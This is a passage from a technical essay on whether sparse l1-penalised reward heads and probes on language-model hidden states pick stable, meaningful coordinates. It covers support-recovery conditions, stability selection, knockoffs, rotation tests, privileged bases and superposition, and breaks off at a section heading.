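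The irrepresentable condition keeps out false inputs, but it doesn't ensure that all the true ones are selected. The true weights must also be large enough that the penalty doesn't set them to zero, which *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) calls the beta-min condition. In linear regression with noise of standard deviation 1 and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, screening out noise in 2,048 coordinates takes a penalty of about √(2·ln(2,048)/n), or 0.138 at n = 800. If w* has length 1 and is spread evenly over 92 coordinates, each weight is 0.104, so a penalty strong enough to exclude the noise would also exclude most of the true inputs. At n = 3,200 the penalty falls to 0.069, which is smaller than the true weights.

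### Nearly identical inputs

When two coordinates are exact copies, any split of a positive weight between them gives the same loss and the same sum of absolute weights, so the penalty favors neither. Near-copies are more realistic. Suppose x₁ has a true weight of 0.1, x₂ has a true weight of 0 and a correlation of 0.99 with x₁, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 1. The irrepresentable condition holds because 0.99 is less than 1, so with enough data the head will select x₁ rather than x₂.

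With 800 observations, x₂ has a higher covariance with the outcome than x₁ in about 42% of samples, and it then enters the head first. Reducing this to 5% takes about 54,000 observations. Replacing x₁ with x₂ loses only 2% of the variance that x₁ explains, so a researcher who tested the head on held-out pairs would have little chance of noticing the mistake.

### Why tuning for prediction lets in false inputs

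Researchers usually choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data. This penalty tends to be too weak for support recovery because it controls both which inputs are selected and how much the weights of the relevant ones shrink. Shrinking large weights on relevant inputs hurts prediction a lot, while an irrelevant input that barely clears the threshold gets a tiny weight and does little damage. The penalty that predicts best therefore keeps shrinkage low and lets in many irrelevant inputs.

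The effect can be large even in ideal conditions. Suppose that 92 of 2,048 uncorrelated coordinates are relevant, all with weights far above the noise. In linear regression, the expected prediction error is smallest when the penalty is about 1.44 times the standard error of a single weight. That penalty selects the 92 relevant coordinates and about 295 irrelevant ones, so about three quarters of the selected coordinates are irrelevant. A penalty of 3.9 standard errors excludes nearly all the irrelevant coordinates, but the prediction error is almost four times as large.

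Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrated the problem on real measurements. They used the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples to predict vitamin production. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, which broke any connection between the shuffled genes and the outcome. When they tuned the model by cross-validation, the standard way to tune for prediction, it still included 14 of the shuffled genes.

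This particular bias does not apply to the frozen head of Yao and colleagues, because they fixed its penalty in advance.

### Evidence from sparse probes on language models

How much this matters depends on how correlated the units are. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) computed the correlation between every pair of neurons over a body of text and clustered the highly correlated ones. A later survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), summarises the result as 85% of neurons being redundant, and at least 92% being removable when optimising for a single downstream task. Those were early transformers, and no comparable measurement seems to exist for the final hidden state of a recent language model, which a reward head takes as input.

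More recent evidence comes from MLP neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained ℓ1-penalised probes on the 348,160 MLP neurons of Google's open model Gemma 3 4B to predict whether its answers to factual questions were wrong. Across three question sets, the probes selected 22 neurons in total, and 19 of them had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Chance alone would not produce correlations this high, since with 500 texts the highest of 348,160 random correlations would be around 0.2. However, some of the correlation may come from the activation measure, which is normalised by the output of the neuron's layer. Neurons in the same layer therefore share a denominator, which makes them rise and fall together.

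Cavus and colleagues also refitted the probes on five bootstrap resamples, drawn with replacement from the original data. They compared the selected sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average similarity was 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45 for the three question sets. Two sets of ten neurons with a similarity of 0.47 share about six. Five resamples is very few, but the averages fit what the theory predicts for correlated inputs. The same probes detected wrong answers well on two of the three question sets, even though the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary.

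*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) comes closer to the setup of a frozen reward head, because its probes select coordinates of hidden states rather than MLP neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald trained ℓ1 probes to distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators, using 9,216 coordinates from the 12 layers of BERT, a language model from 2018. Over 15 fits per generator, the sets of selected coordinates had an average Jaccard similarity between 0.67 and 0.76. This overlap is limited evidence of stability for two reasons. The fits came from five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds, so any two of them shared at least about three quarters of their training texts. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the penalty and sample size to make the selection stable, subject to keeping at least 50 coordinates.

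Their preliminary sweep over penalties and sample sizes is more informative. Ranges are over the six generators:

| Texts | Penalty | Coordinates selected | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | strong | 78–103 | 0.68–0.75 |
| 7,500 | ten times weaker | 283–642 | 0.44–0.54 |
| 1,000 | ten times weaker | 86–122 | 0.13–0.28 |

("Ten times weaker" refers to the setting C in their software, 0.05 against 0.005.) The last row most closely matches the reward head with about 92 coordinates and 800 pairs. Two probes of that kind shared roughly a fifth to two fifths of their coordinates. That is far above chance, which would give a similarity of about 0.005, but most of the selected coordinates change from one sample to the next. The similarity is also inflated for the larger samples, because the pool held only enough texts for one draw of 10,000, and two draws of 7,500 must overlap heavily.

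A reward head may well be less stable than Blicharz and Grunwald's probes, because human preferences are much noisier than the labels in text detection, where their dense probes were 90–99% accurate. But their probes could choose among 12 layers. Each layer adds to a running sum, so the same coordinate can have nearly the same value in neighbouring layers, which can make the choice between them unstable. A head that uses only the last layer avoids this problem.

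Other results suggest that many different supports can predict about equally well. When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected coordinates with their average values, a dense probe lost only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five of the six generators and about one point for the sixth. A probe restricted to the most consistently selected coordinates still reached 86.5–97.2%, so the information was present both in the selected set and in the rest. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) compared selected neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. Selection helped most with small sets, but a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. Support sizes also vary widely between studies of hallucination detection. The probes of Cavus and colleagues used 2 to 10 neurons, while those in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) kept 1,619 to 3,806. The models and data differ, but a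 gap that wide suggests that support size depends heavily on the researcher's settings.

Ranking neurons one at a time may be more stable than fitting them jointly, because near-copies then don't compete for weight. In *RACE* (2026), the top 1% of MLP neurons scored on 100 examples had a similarity of 0.82 to the top 1% scored on all 378. The 100 examples were among the 378, which inflates the agreement. Ranking neurons individually also leaves redundant ones in the list.

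No study seems to have measured whether sparse reward heads select the same coordinates across samples or seeds.

### Remedies and what they guarantee

The elastic net, which Cavus and colleagues credit to Zou and Hastie, adds an ℓ2 penalty to the ℓ1 penalty. Splitting a weight equally between two identical inputs minimises the sum of squares, so the elastic net keeps both and gives them equal weights. The list of selected inputs is therefore longer but less arbitrary. But the added penalty does not keep out false inputs. In the three-input example at λ = 0.1, adding an ℓ2 penalty of 0.1 raises the weight on x₃ from 0.07 to 0.27 and lowers the other two to 0.67.

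A simple alternative is to fit the ℓ1 head, discard the small weights and refit. The adaptive lasso instead refits with heavier penalties on inputs whose first weights were small. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) notes that both methods need much weaker conditions than the irrepresentable condition. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) helps explain why, since it shows that when the condition fails, the lasso can still keep the true inputs and add a limited number of false ones, and the weights still converge. In the example, a cutoff of 0.5 selects the right inputs at λ = 0.1, but no cutoff works at λ = 0.5 because x₃ has the largest weight. Meinshausen and Bühlmann object that there is little guidance on how to choose the penalty and the cutoff in practice.

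Their own proposal, stability selection, fits the head on many random halves of the data and keeps the inputs that appear in at least a fraction π of the fits. If each fit selects q of the p inputs on average, the expected number of false inputs in the final list is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

For p = 2,048 and π = 0.9, the bound is 5.2 false inputs for fits of 92 coordinates and just below one for fits of 40. The proof assumes that the original method does no worse than guessing and that the irrelevant inputs are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the method treats them all alike. Correlated coordinates can easily break the second assumption. In the three-input example, the irrelevant input x₃ enters every fit, so stability selection would keep it.

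Shah and Samworth remove both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) by using pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data. But their guarantee only limits how many inputs with a low chance of selection in a single fit end up on the list. x₃ has a high chance, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso does address this case. It multiplies the penalty on each input by a random factor in every fit. If each factor is 1 or 2 with equal probability, x₃ stays out whenever its penalty exceeds 0.6 times the sum of the other two, which happens in three of the eight combinations. With a small λ, x₁ and x₂ still enter every time, but x₃ enters in only 62.5% of fits, so a cutoff of 90% removes it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the method can find the true support when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided that small sets of inputs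 are not too close to redundant and the true weights are large enough.

Near-copies create the opposite problem for stability selection. If two coordinates each enter half the fits, neither reaches the cutoff, even though every fit includes one of them. A better measure is how often at least one member of the group enters. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) develops a version of stability selection for correlated groups. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) combined the elastic net with stability selection to find neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predict citation errors. This combination seems sensible for correlated neurons.

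*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduces a way to limit the share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. The method builds a fake copy of every input, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original but no connection of its own to the outcome. It then runs the selection on originals and knockoffs together. An irrelevant input is as likely to rank below its knockoff as above it, so the number of knockoffs that rank above their originals gives an estimate of how many irrelevant inputs were selected by chance. This lets the method control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant inputs on the list. At a rate of 10%, a list of 100 inputs should contain at most about 10 irrelevant ones.

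The guarantee applies to linear regression with at least as many observations as inputs. Eight hundred pairs would be too few for 2,048 coordinates, and binary preferences do not fit the linear model. A later version, model-X knockoffs, allows any kind of outcome but requires the joint distribution of the inputs, which one would have to estimate. Knockoffs can handle x₃ correctly, because x₃ adds nothing once x₁ and x₂ are known. But when a coordinate has a near-copy, its knockoff must be nearly identical to it, so the coordinate can rarely score clearly higher than its knockoff and may drop off the list.

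### A resampling test for a reward head

Anyone with the stored hidden states of a preference dataset could test the support of a sparse reward head as follows.

1. Compute the difference vector for each pair and divide every coordinate by its root mean square, so that the penalty treats all coordinates equally.
2. Take 6,400 pairs and split them at random into two halves, keeping pairs with the same prompt together. Repeat this 50 times.
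3. Fit an ℓ1 head on each half with a solver that produces exact zeros. Adjust the penalty so that every head has 40 coordinates.
4. Record how often each coordinate appears, and the Jaccard similarity between the two halves of each split. Two random sets of 40 would have a similarity of about 0.01.
5. Group coordinates with correlations above 0.7 and repeat the comparison for groups.
6. Repeat the test with the chosen and rejected responses swapped at random, to see how much agreement arises without any real preferences.

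The two halves of a split share no pairs, which avoids the main weakness of the BERT figures. The rm-static dataset is large enough to run the whole test on eleven separate sets of 6,400 pairs. If the single coordinates selected differ between halves but the groups match, the likely cause is that some coordinates are near-copies of each other, and interpretation should focus on the groups.

Agreement alone would not rule out an input like x₃. To do that, one can keep the real difference vectors, choose a weight vector with 40 non-zero entries, simulate the choices from the Bradley–Terry model at a realistic level of noise, and check which coordinates the penalised head selects. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their method in a similar way, with real inputs and artificial weights. If the head fails to find those 40 coordinates, there is no reason to trust the ones it selects from human choices.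 If it does find them, but heads trained on different halves of the human choices still select different coordinates, then preferences probably don't depend on a short list of coordinates in that representation.

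## Whether single coordinates carry meaning

A head could pass every resampling test and still have a meaningless support. If it selects the same 40 coordinates in every half of the data, they are probably the best 40 of the 2,048 available. But those 2,048 axes are just the ones the model's implementation uses, and anyone could describe the same hidden states with different axes. The third claim, that a head selects among meaningful units, therefore needs a reason to prefer the model's own axes.

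### Sparsity depends on the axes

A rotation matrix R turns every vector in the representation space while preserving all lengths and angles. Rotating both the hidden states h and the weights w leaves every text's score unchanged, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, but it generally removes the zeros from the weight vector. In two dimensions, for example, a 45-degree rotation changes the weight vector (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71).

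The change is larger in 2,048 dimensions. Suppose a head uses only one coordinate, with a weight of 1. After a random rotation, its weight vector points in a random direction, so practically every entry is non-zero, with a typical size of 1/√2,048, or 0.022. The sum of the absolute weights rises from 1 to about √(2 × 2,048/π), or 36, but the head still ranks every pair of responses the same way.

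Rotating the axes can also make a dense head sparse. If the first axis points along the weight vector w, any linear head has exactly one non-zero weight. The statement that a reward is a single direction in the representation is therefore true of every linear reward head, and gives no information about the language model.

The choice of axes does matter for learning. Yao and colleagues' slow-rate guarantee is proportional to the sum of the absolute true weights, so the number of pairs it requires grows with the square of that sum. For a vector of length 1 with 92 equal nonzero weights, a random rotation raises the sum from 9.6 to 36. If the coordinates keep the same scale, the guarantee then requires about 14 times as many pairs.

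A sparse head can nevertheless do fairly well on arbitrary axes. Suppose the true weight vector points in a random direction, and the coordinates of the difference vectors are independent and normal with equal variance. The 92 weights largest in magnitude, out of 2,048, then account for about 26% of the weight vector's squared length. If a head uses only those weights, its predicted reward differences have a correlation of 0.51 with the true ones, and it picks the response with the higher true reward in 67% of pairs. With 92 coordinates chosen at random, the correlation is 0.21 and the accuracy is 57%. Selected coordinates can clearly outperform random ones even when no axis is special, so outperforming them does not by itself show that the selected coordinates carry meaning.

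Correlations between coordinates make sparse prediction even easier. If all the difference vectors lay in a 90-dimensional subspace, almost any 92 coordinates would determine the whole vector, and a head on those 92 could reproduce any dense head exactly. Real hidden states aren't confined this strictly, but they tend to vary much more along some directions than others. A sparse head may therefore be accurate because of these correlations, even if the coordinates it uses have no individual meaning.

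### When the ℓ1 penalty has an advantage

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties for logistic regression. Ng proves that if some weight vector with r non-zero entries of limited size predicts well from d inputs between −1 and 1, then ℓ1-penalised logistic regression, with its penalty tuned on held-out data, can predict nearly as well. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with d, multiplied by a polynomial in r, the size of the weights and the required precision. The proof bounds prediction error but does not show that the method selects the inputs with non-zero weights in that vector.

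The ℓ2 penalty can't exploit sparsity in this way, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights. If every input is rotated by R, the ℓ2 solution rotates by R too, and the predictions stay the same. Ng calls such a method rotationally invariant. Unpenalised logistic regression is also rotationally invariant if its solution is unique or if one takes the limit of ever weaker ℓ2 penalties.

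He then proves that for every rotationally invariant method, there is a problem where the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold, yet the method needs at least on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. He starts from the known result that, for some distribution of inputs, learning an arbitrary linear classifier takes that many examples. Rotating the problem so that the classifier's direction lies along the first axis leaves only one input that matters. A rotationally invariant method makes the same predictions after the rotation, so it needs just as much data.

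In Ng's simulations, the ℓ1 head reached a low error with 100 examples when only one of 1,000 inputs was relevant. The ℓ2 head's error rapidly approached 50% as he added irrelevant inputs. The ℓ1 head also had a lower error than the ℓ2 head when three inputs were relevant, and when every input mattered but each true weight was half the previous one.

All these problems were sparse, or nearly sparse, on the axes that the ℓ1 head used. After a random rotation, the ℓ1 head would lose its advantage, while the ℓ2 head would do just as well as before. The lower bound also describes a worst case. An ℓ2 head can learn quickly if competing responses differ mainly along a few directions and preferences follow those directions. The unpenalised head in the Llama-3.2-1B experiment is therefore a weak representative of the rotationally invariant methods.

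### Which axes a transformer singles out

A reward head reads the final value of the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why the model's design should make the stream's coordinates arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through learned matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting all those matrices to match would change the coordinates but not the function the model computes.

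Normalisation complicates this only slightly. Llama models divide the final hidden state by its root mean square, which rotation doesn't affect, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains act along particular axes, but one can fold them into the next matrix without changing the model's output.

The neurons inside an MLP layer are different, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The result depends on the axes, so rotating their activations before this function changes what the network computes, even if we rotate back afterward. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1).

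*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when features have an incentive, but no guarantee, to line up with its axes. It lists the residual stream as an example without a privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP neurons because these do have one. They saw no reason to expect sparsity in the residual stream, except for possible quirks of optimisation.

### What training does to the axes

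Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, because if they were, a large feature should be spread across many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They counted any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier and found 20–60 coordinates with outliers in a typical layer.

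They also measured kurtosis, which needs no cutoff. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a set of numbers' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when there are more extreme values. If features point in random directions, the entries of a hidden state should look normally distributed. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3.

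Several variants of the model helped to narrow down the cause:

| Model | Values in the residual stream | Values inside the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | many extremes | same axes as the stream |
| One gain for all coordinates, no mean subtraction | many extremes, perhaps slightly more | same axes as the stream |
| One fixed rotation between the stream and all layers | kurtosis about 3 | many extremes |
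| A different fixed rotation at each connection | kurtosis about 3 | few extremes |

The second row rules out the per-coordinate gains as the cause of the outliers. Numerical rounding was another possible cause, but rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, and the models with built-in rotations trained as well as the standard one. Outliers seem to arise when all the layers compute on the same axes, and the model doesn't need the outliers to work well.

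The remaining possible cause of the outliers is Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. Because it scales each weight separately, the result depends on the choice of axes, unlike with plain gradient descent. Small models trained with plain gradient descent do not seem to develop the outliers, which supports this explanation, though Elhage and colleagues do not claim it is proven.

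Outliers are weak evidence that coordinates in general carry meaning. In a vector of 1,280 normally distributed entries, changing one entry to 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. A model could have a few dozen unusual coordinates and more than a thousand arbitrary ones. An outlier coordinate also needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) addresses the question more directly by examining the weights of ridge heads (linear heads with an ℓ2 penalty) that predict linguistic labels and ratings of words for perceptual and emotional qualities. In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones. A separate measure of how far features align with the axes started small and grew with training across 29 training checkpoints of five Pythia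 models. Training therefore seems to align some readable features with the coordinates, at least partly.

Differences in scale between coordinates can also raise kurtosis, so high kurtosis doesn't mean that most weights are zero. If half the weights are normally distributed with a typical size of 1 and the other half with a typical size of 3, the kurtosis is 4.9 even if no coordinate has a meaning of its own.

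*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small transformers with 64 coordinates, trained from different random seeds on a language of nested brackets. A dictionary of directions learned from one model failed to reconstruct the activations of the others. Applying a single rotation to each model's activations restored the explained variance to within 0.025 of its usual value. These rotations were nearly as far from no rotation as a random one would be (9.4–10.7, compared with 11.3).

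The distance is weak evidence that single coordinates lack meaning, because it would be about the same if the models had the same meaningful coordinates in a different order. A better check would be whether each row of the rotation matrix has one large entry, as it would if the coordinates were only shuffled, or many small ones.

The rotations were not fully random either. The reported distances imply that the diagonal entries of each matrix sum to between about 7 and 20, while the sum for a random rotation would rarely exceed 3. The models shared their token embeddings, which may have held the axes partly in place. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests that residual connections pull later layers towards the axes of the input embedding. In its experiments on vision networks, freezing the early layers of one network and training new later layers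 on top made the resulting axes more consistent.

### Large coordinates are cheap to select

Even coordinates with no special meaning can attract the ℓ1 penalty if they vary more than the rest. Consider two coordinates at n = 800 with the penalty from the frozen-head experiment, under which a coordinate enters an empty head if its average difference exceeds 0.035. One coordinate is relevant, with a typical difference of 0.2 and an average of 0.02 in favour of the chosen response. The other is an irrelevant outlier, with a typical difference of 4 and a true average of zero. The share of samples in which each would enter is:

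| Coordinate | Original scale | After dividing by the typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1.5% | 97% |
| Irrelevant outlier | 80% | 32% |

On the original scale, the head nearly always misses the relevant coordinate and usually selects the irrelevant one. (The 32% is the rate found earlier for irrelevant coordinates with a typical difference of 1.) Outliers cause less trouble if they have about the same value for both responses, because they then cancel. A coordinate's effect depends on how much it differs within pairs, which could be quite different from its magnitude.

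The gains in the final normalisation have the same effect, because a coordinate with a larger gain varies more. Language-model training set these gains to improve next-token prediction. If the head takes the hidden state after the gains are applied, as in the usual Llama reward model, they influence which coordinates appear to matter for preferences. Yet the gains could be folded into the next matrix without changing the language model's predictions.

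Dividing each coordinate by its typical difference removes these effects, but it puts a coordinate that barely varies, and whose variation is mostly noise, on the same scale as the others. Rescaling also depends on the axes, so an ℓ2 head is no longer rotationally invariant if each coordinate is rescaled after the data is rotated.

### More features than coordinates

A deeper reason to doubt that single coordinates carry meaning is that a language model probably represents far more than 2,048 properties of a text. It can do so through superposition, storing features along overlapping directions, because only a few features are active in any one text.

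Suppose a model has two coordinates and three features, such as politeness, humour and mentions of food. It can assign them directions 120 degrees apart:

- politeness: (1, 0)
- humour: (−0.5, 0.87)
- food: (−0.5, −0.87)

The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the active features. For a text that is only humorous, a head pointing along the humour direction gives a score of 1, and the politeness and food heads each give −0.5. If the text is both polite and humorous, the politeness and humour heads each give 0.5 and the food head gives −1. A threshold at zero classifies every feature correctly in both cases. When all three features are active, their directions cancel and the hidden state is zero, the same as when none are active.

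The second coordinate is positive for humour and negative for food, while the first mixes all three features, so neither has a simple description. A reward that depended only on humour would need weights on both coordinates. In a larger model whose feature directions are random relative to the axes, a reward that depended on one feature would need a weight on almost every coordinate, so we can't infer from a dense head that preferences are complicated.

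In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask when a linear head can read features stored in this way. They distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility also requires that, for each feature, some linear head recovers its value to within an error of ε.

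Let m be the number of features, t the largest number active in any text, and d the number of coordinates. A nonlinear method can recover all the features when d is around t·ln(m/t). If linear heads have to work for every possible combination of active features, d of order t²·ln m is enough, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that the t² factor is essentially unavoidable. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a feature is absent, because the model could store it linearly but with so many others active that no linear head can read it accurately.

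The square comes from interference. When a head reads one feature, every other active feature adds an error proportional to its overlap with the head. If each overlap is at most ε/t, the total error stays below ε even when all the errors have the same sign. For 20,000 features in 2,048 dimensions, random directions can keep all the overlaps below about 0.14. Telling 0 from 1 requires a total error below 0.5, so this construction guarantees correct readings for at most three active features.

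Errors normally have mixed signs and partly cancel. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that d of order t·ln m is enough if the heads may occasionally fail. In the same example without noise, the bound allows 16 active features with 99% probability. It assumes that feature directions are random, and Vompa notes that we don't know how far language models rely on linear accessibility. Both figures are guarantees, so the true limits may be higher. They make it plausible that a linear head can read many features that have no coordinate of their own.

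Garg and colleagues also show that the direction along which a model stores a feature can differ from the direction a head needs to read it. Suppose a model stores politeness along (1, 0) and humour along (0.6, 0.8). To read politeness without interference from humour, a head needs the weights (1, −0.75), because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The corresponding weights for humour are (0, 1.25).

The politeness head therefore needs the second coordinate, which contains no information about politeness, to subtract the humour that leaks into the first. A researcher who saw that texts with high values on the second coordinate were humorous might conclude that the head rewards or punishes humour, when humour has no effect on its output. A single weight can mislead even if its coordinate has a clear meaning.

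### A random rotation test

A rotation test can show whether a reward head benefits from the model's own axes. The test first rescales the difference vectors once, so that large coordinates have no advantage, then fits the ℓ1 head and measures its accuracy on unseen pairs. It repeats the fit and measurement after multiplying all the rescaled vectors by the same random rotation matrix, and does this for, say, 19 different rotations. If the original axes were no better than random ones, they would have the highest of the 20 accuracies only 5% of the time.

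The penalty should be adjusted separately for each set of axes. Comparing accuracy at several support sizes, perhaps 10, 40, 92 and 300, is also better than comparing it only at the penalty that predicts best. An ℓ2 head is a useful check on the code because rotation should not change its predictions unless the coordinates are rescaled afterwards.

A strong signal in one coordinate would be easy to detect. If a coordinate's average difference across 800 pairs is half the size of its typical difference, that average is about 14 standard errors from zero. After a random rotation, the same signal contributes only about 0.3 standard errors to a typical new coordinate, so it would be hard to detect with the ℓ1 head.

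| Accuracy after rotation | Support needed after rotation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Larger | The signal lies mostly along a few of the model's axes |
| Unchanged | Larger | The axes allow a shorter list, but regularisation alone can explain the accuracy |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model's coordinates are no better than random directions |
| Rises | Same or smaller | The original axes hinder selection, perhaps because of correlated coordinates |

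The third outcome would most weaken the case for interpreting coordinates. A researcher could still describe the texts that activate each selected coordinate, but would have just as much reason to treat a similar description of a random direction as an explanation of the model. A fall in accuracy would justify looking more closely at the coordinates, but it would not show that a person could make sense of them.

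If rotation lowers accuracy, two variations would help to explain why. The first rotates all but the 60 or so most extreme coordinates. If accuracy then stays the same, the outliers are the only special axes. The second transforms the difference vectors before rotation so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, while changing the original axes as little as possible. Rotation then leaves the correlations at zero, so they can't explain a fall in accuracy. This transformation needs many more pairs than coordinates, but rm-static has enough.

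Nobody seems to have run the full test on a sparse reward head, and Yao and colleagues report no rotated fits. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) sets out the relevant mathematics for autoencoders, where rotation doesn't affect a probe that uses all the coordinates but can hurt one that uses only a few. The closest experiment is the comparison of ridge weights in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, which measures how unevenly the weights are distributed but not how well an ℓ1 head predicts after refitting. If preferences behave like the linguistic features in that paper, rotation would probably reduce a reward head's accuracy somewhat at small support sizes and only slightly at larger ones.

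The test could also compare other kinds of unit. The architecture gives more reason to expect individual MLP neurons to be meaningful, and a learned dictionary is meant to recover the feature directions themselves. For a head on the final hidden state, the model's own coordinates are the easiest units to use, but there is currently little reason to think that most of them are individually meaningful.

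## Inspecting the selected units

Suppose a sparse reward head gives coordinate 517 a large negative weight. A researcher reads the ten responses with the highest values of this coordinate, finds an apology in eight of them, and labels the coordinate "apology". Those ten responses can't test the label, because the researcher chose it to fit them. The fourth claim, that a person can say what the selected units represent, requires tests that could show a label to be wrong.

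### Three tests of a description

The most direct test of a description is whether it predicts when the unit is active on new texts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new responses contain an apology. If the coordinate is high on 40 responses and 30 of those contain an apology, its precision is 75% (30 of 40) and its recall is 60% (30 of 50). The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines them into one number, here 0.67. Reading only the ten highest responses would miss most of the false positives and all 20 responses that contain an apology but have a low coordinate.

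Another test is whether a person can predict the head's output from the units' descriptions and weights. For a reward head, the person predicts which of two responses gets the higher score, and chance accuracy is 50%. This tests all the selected units together. The person can fail even if every description is accurate, because nobody can add up 2,000 contributions mentally.

A description should also correctly predict the effect of an intervention. If coordinate 517 represents apologies, adding an apology to a response should raise the coordinate and lower the score. Changing the coordinate directly doesn't test the description when the head is linear, because raising it by 1 changes the score by exactly its weight, whatever it represents. Direct changes are informative only when further layers of the network process the result.

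None of these tests involves counting weights. Sparsity makes the second test easier by shortening the list of selected units, but it doesn't help with the first, because even a head with a single non-zero weight may use an axis that nobody can describe.

### Single neurons in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues carried out the founding study of sparse probes on language-model neurons. They probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for properties such as a text's language, a word's part of speech and a named person's occupation. The units were MLP neurons, which form a basis privileged by the architecture.

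Finding the best k neurons among thousands is intractable in general, so they compared several shortcuts. The simplest, mean difference, subtracts a neuron's average activation on texts without the property from its average on texts with it, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and refits, repeating with a smaller k each time. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k neurons and can prove that no other set fits better. To save time, they limited this search to the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped it after a minute, so the result is at best the optimal set among those 50.

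Whatever the selection method, they then fitted the same kind of classifier to the chosen neurons. These are average F1 scores on unseen texts, taking the best layer for each property and model:

| Selection method | One neuron | Eight neurons | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| ℓ1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
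| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Selecting neurons clearly helps, but the choice of selection method matters little. Eight random neurons recover a good part of the signal, so a decent score from a small set is weak evidence that its neurons specialise in the property.

Gurnee and colleagues found the most clearly specialized neurons in the middle layers. Some are active on almost every token of French text and hardly at all on other languages. Another is active on the word "return" in the programming language Go, but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase on French text was 0.2%.

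These neurons pass two of the tests fairly well, but with exceptions that are missing from a short label. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have proved that any neuron has a single meaning, because even a search through billions of tokens could miss a rare second meaning.

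In the first quarter of the layers, weights fit a different pattern, in which many neurons share each property and each neuron serves many properties. In early layers of the one-billion-parameter model, the best individual neurons identified two-word phrases better than the best random mixtures of neurons did. This comparison resembles the rotation test for reward heads, and here the model's own axes, its individual neurons, had the advantage.

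Larger models represented properties more sparsely on average. They used fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, but about the same number for parts of speech and two-word phrases. The smallest models were the sparsest for some simple properties of the text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model can divide a coarse property among several more specific neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

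Sparse probes did poorly when researchers looked for neurons that distinguish false statements from true ones. Accuracy kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% on the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected a reaction to unexpected endings rather than falsehood. Raters presumably care a good deal about whether an answer is true, so a sparse reward head should ideally detect truth. Truth could still lie along one direction of the hidden state, but a short list of neurons would not reveal it.

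### "Social security"

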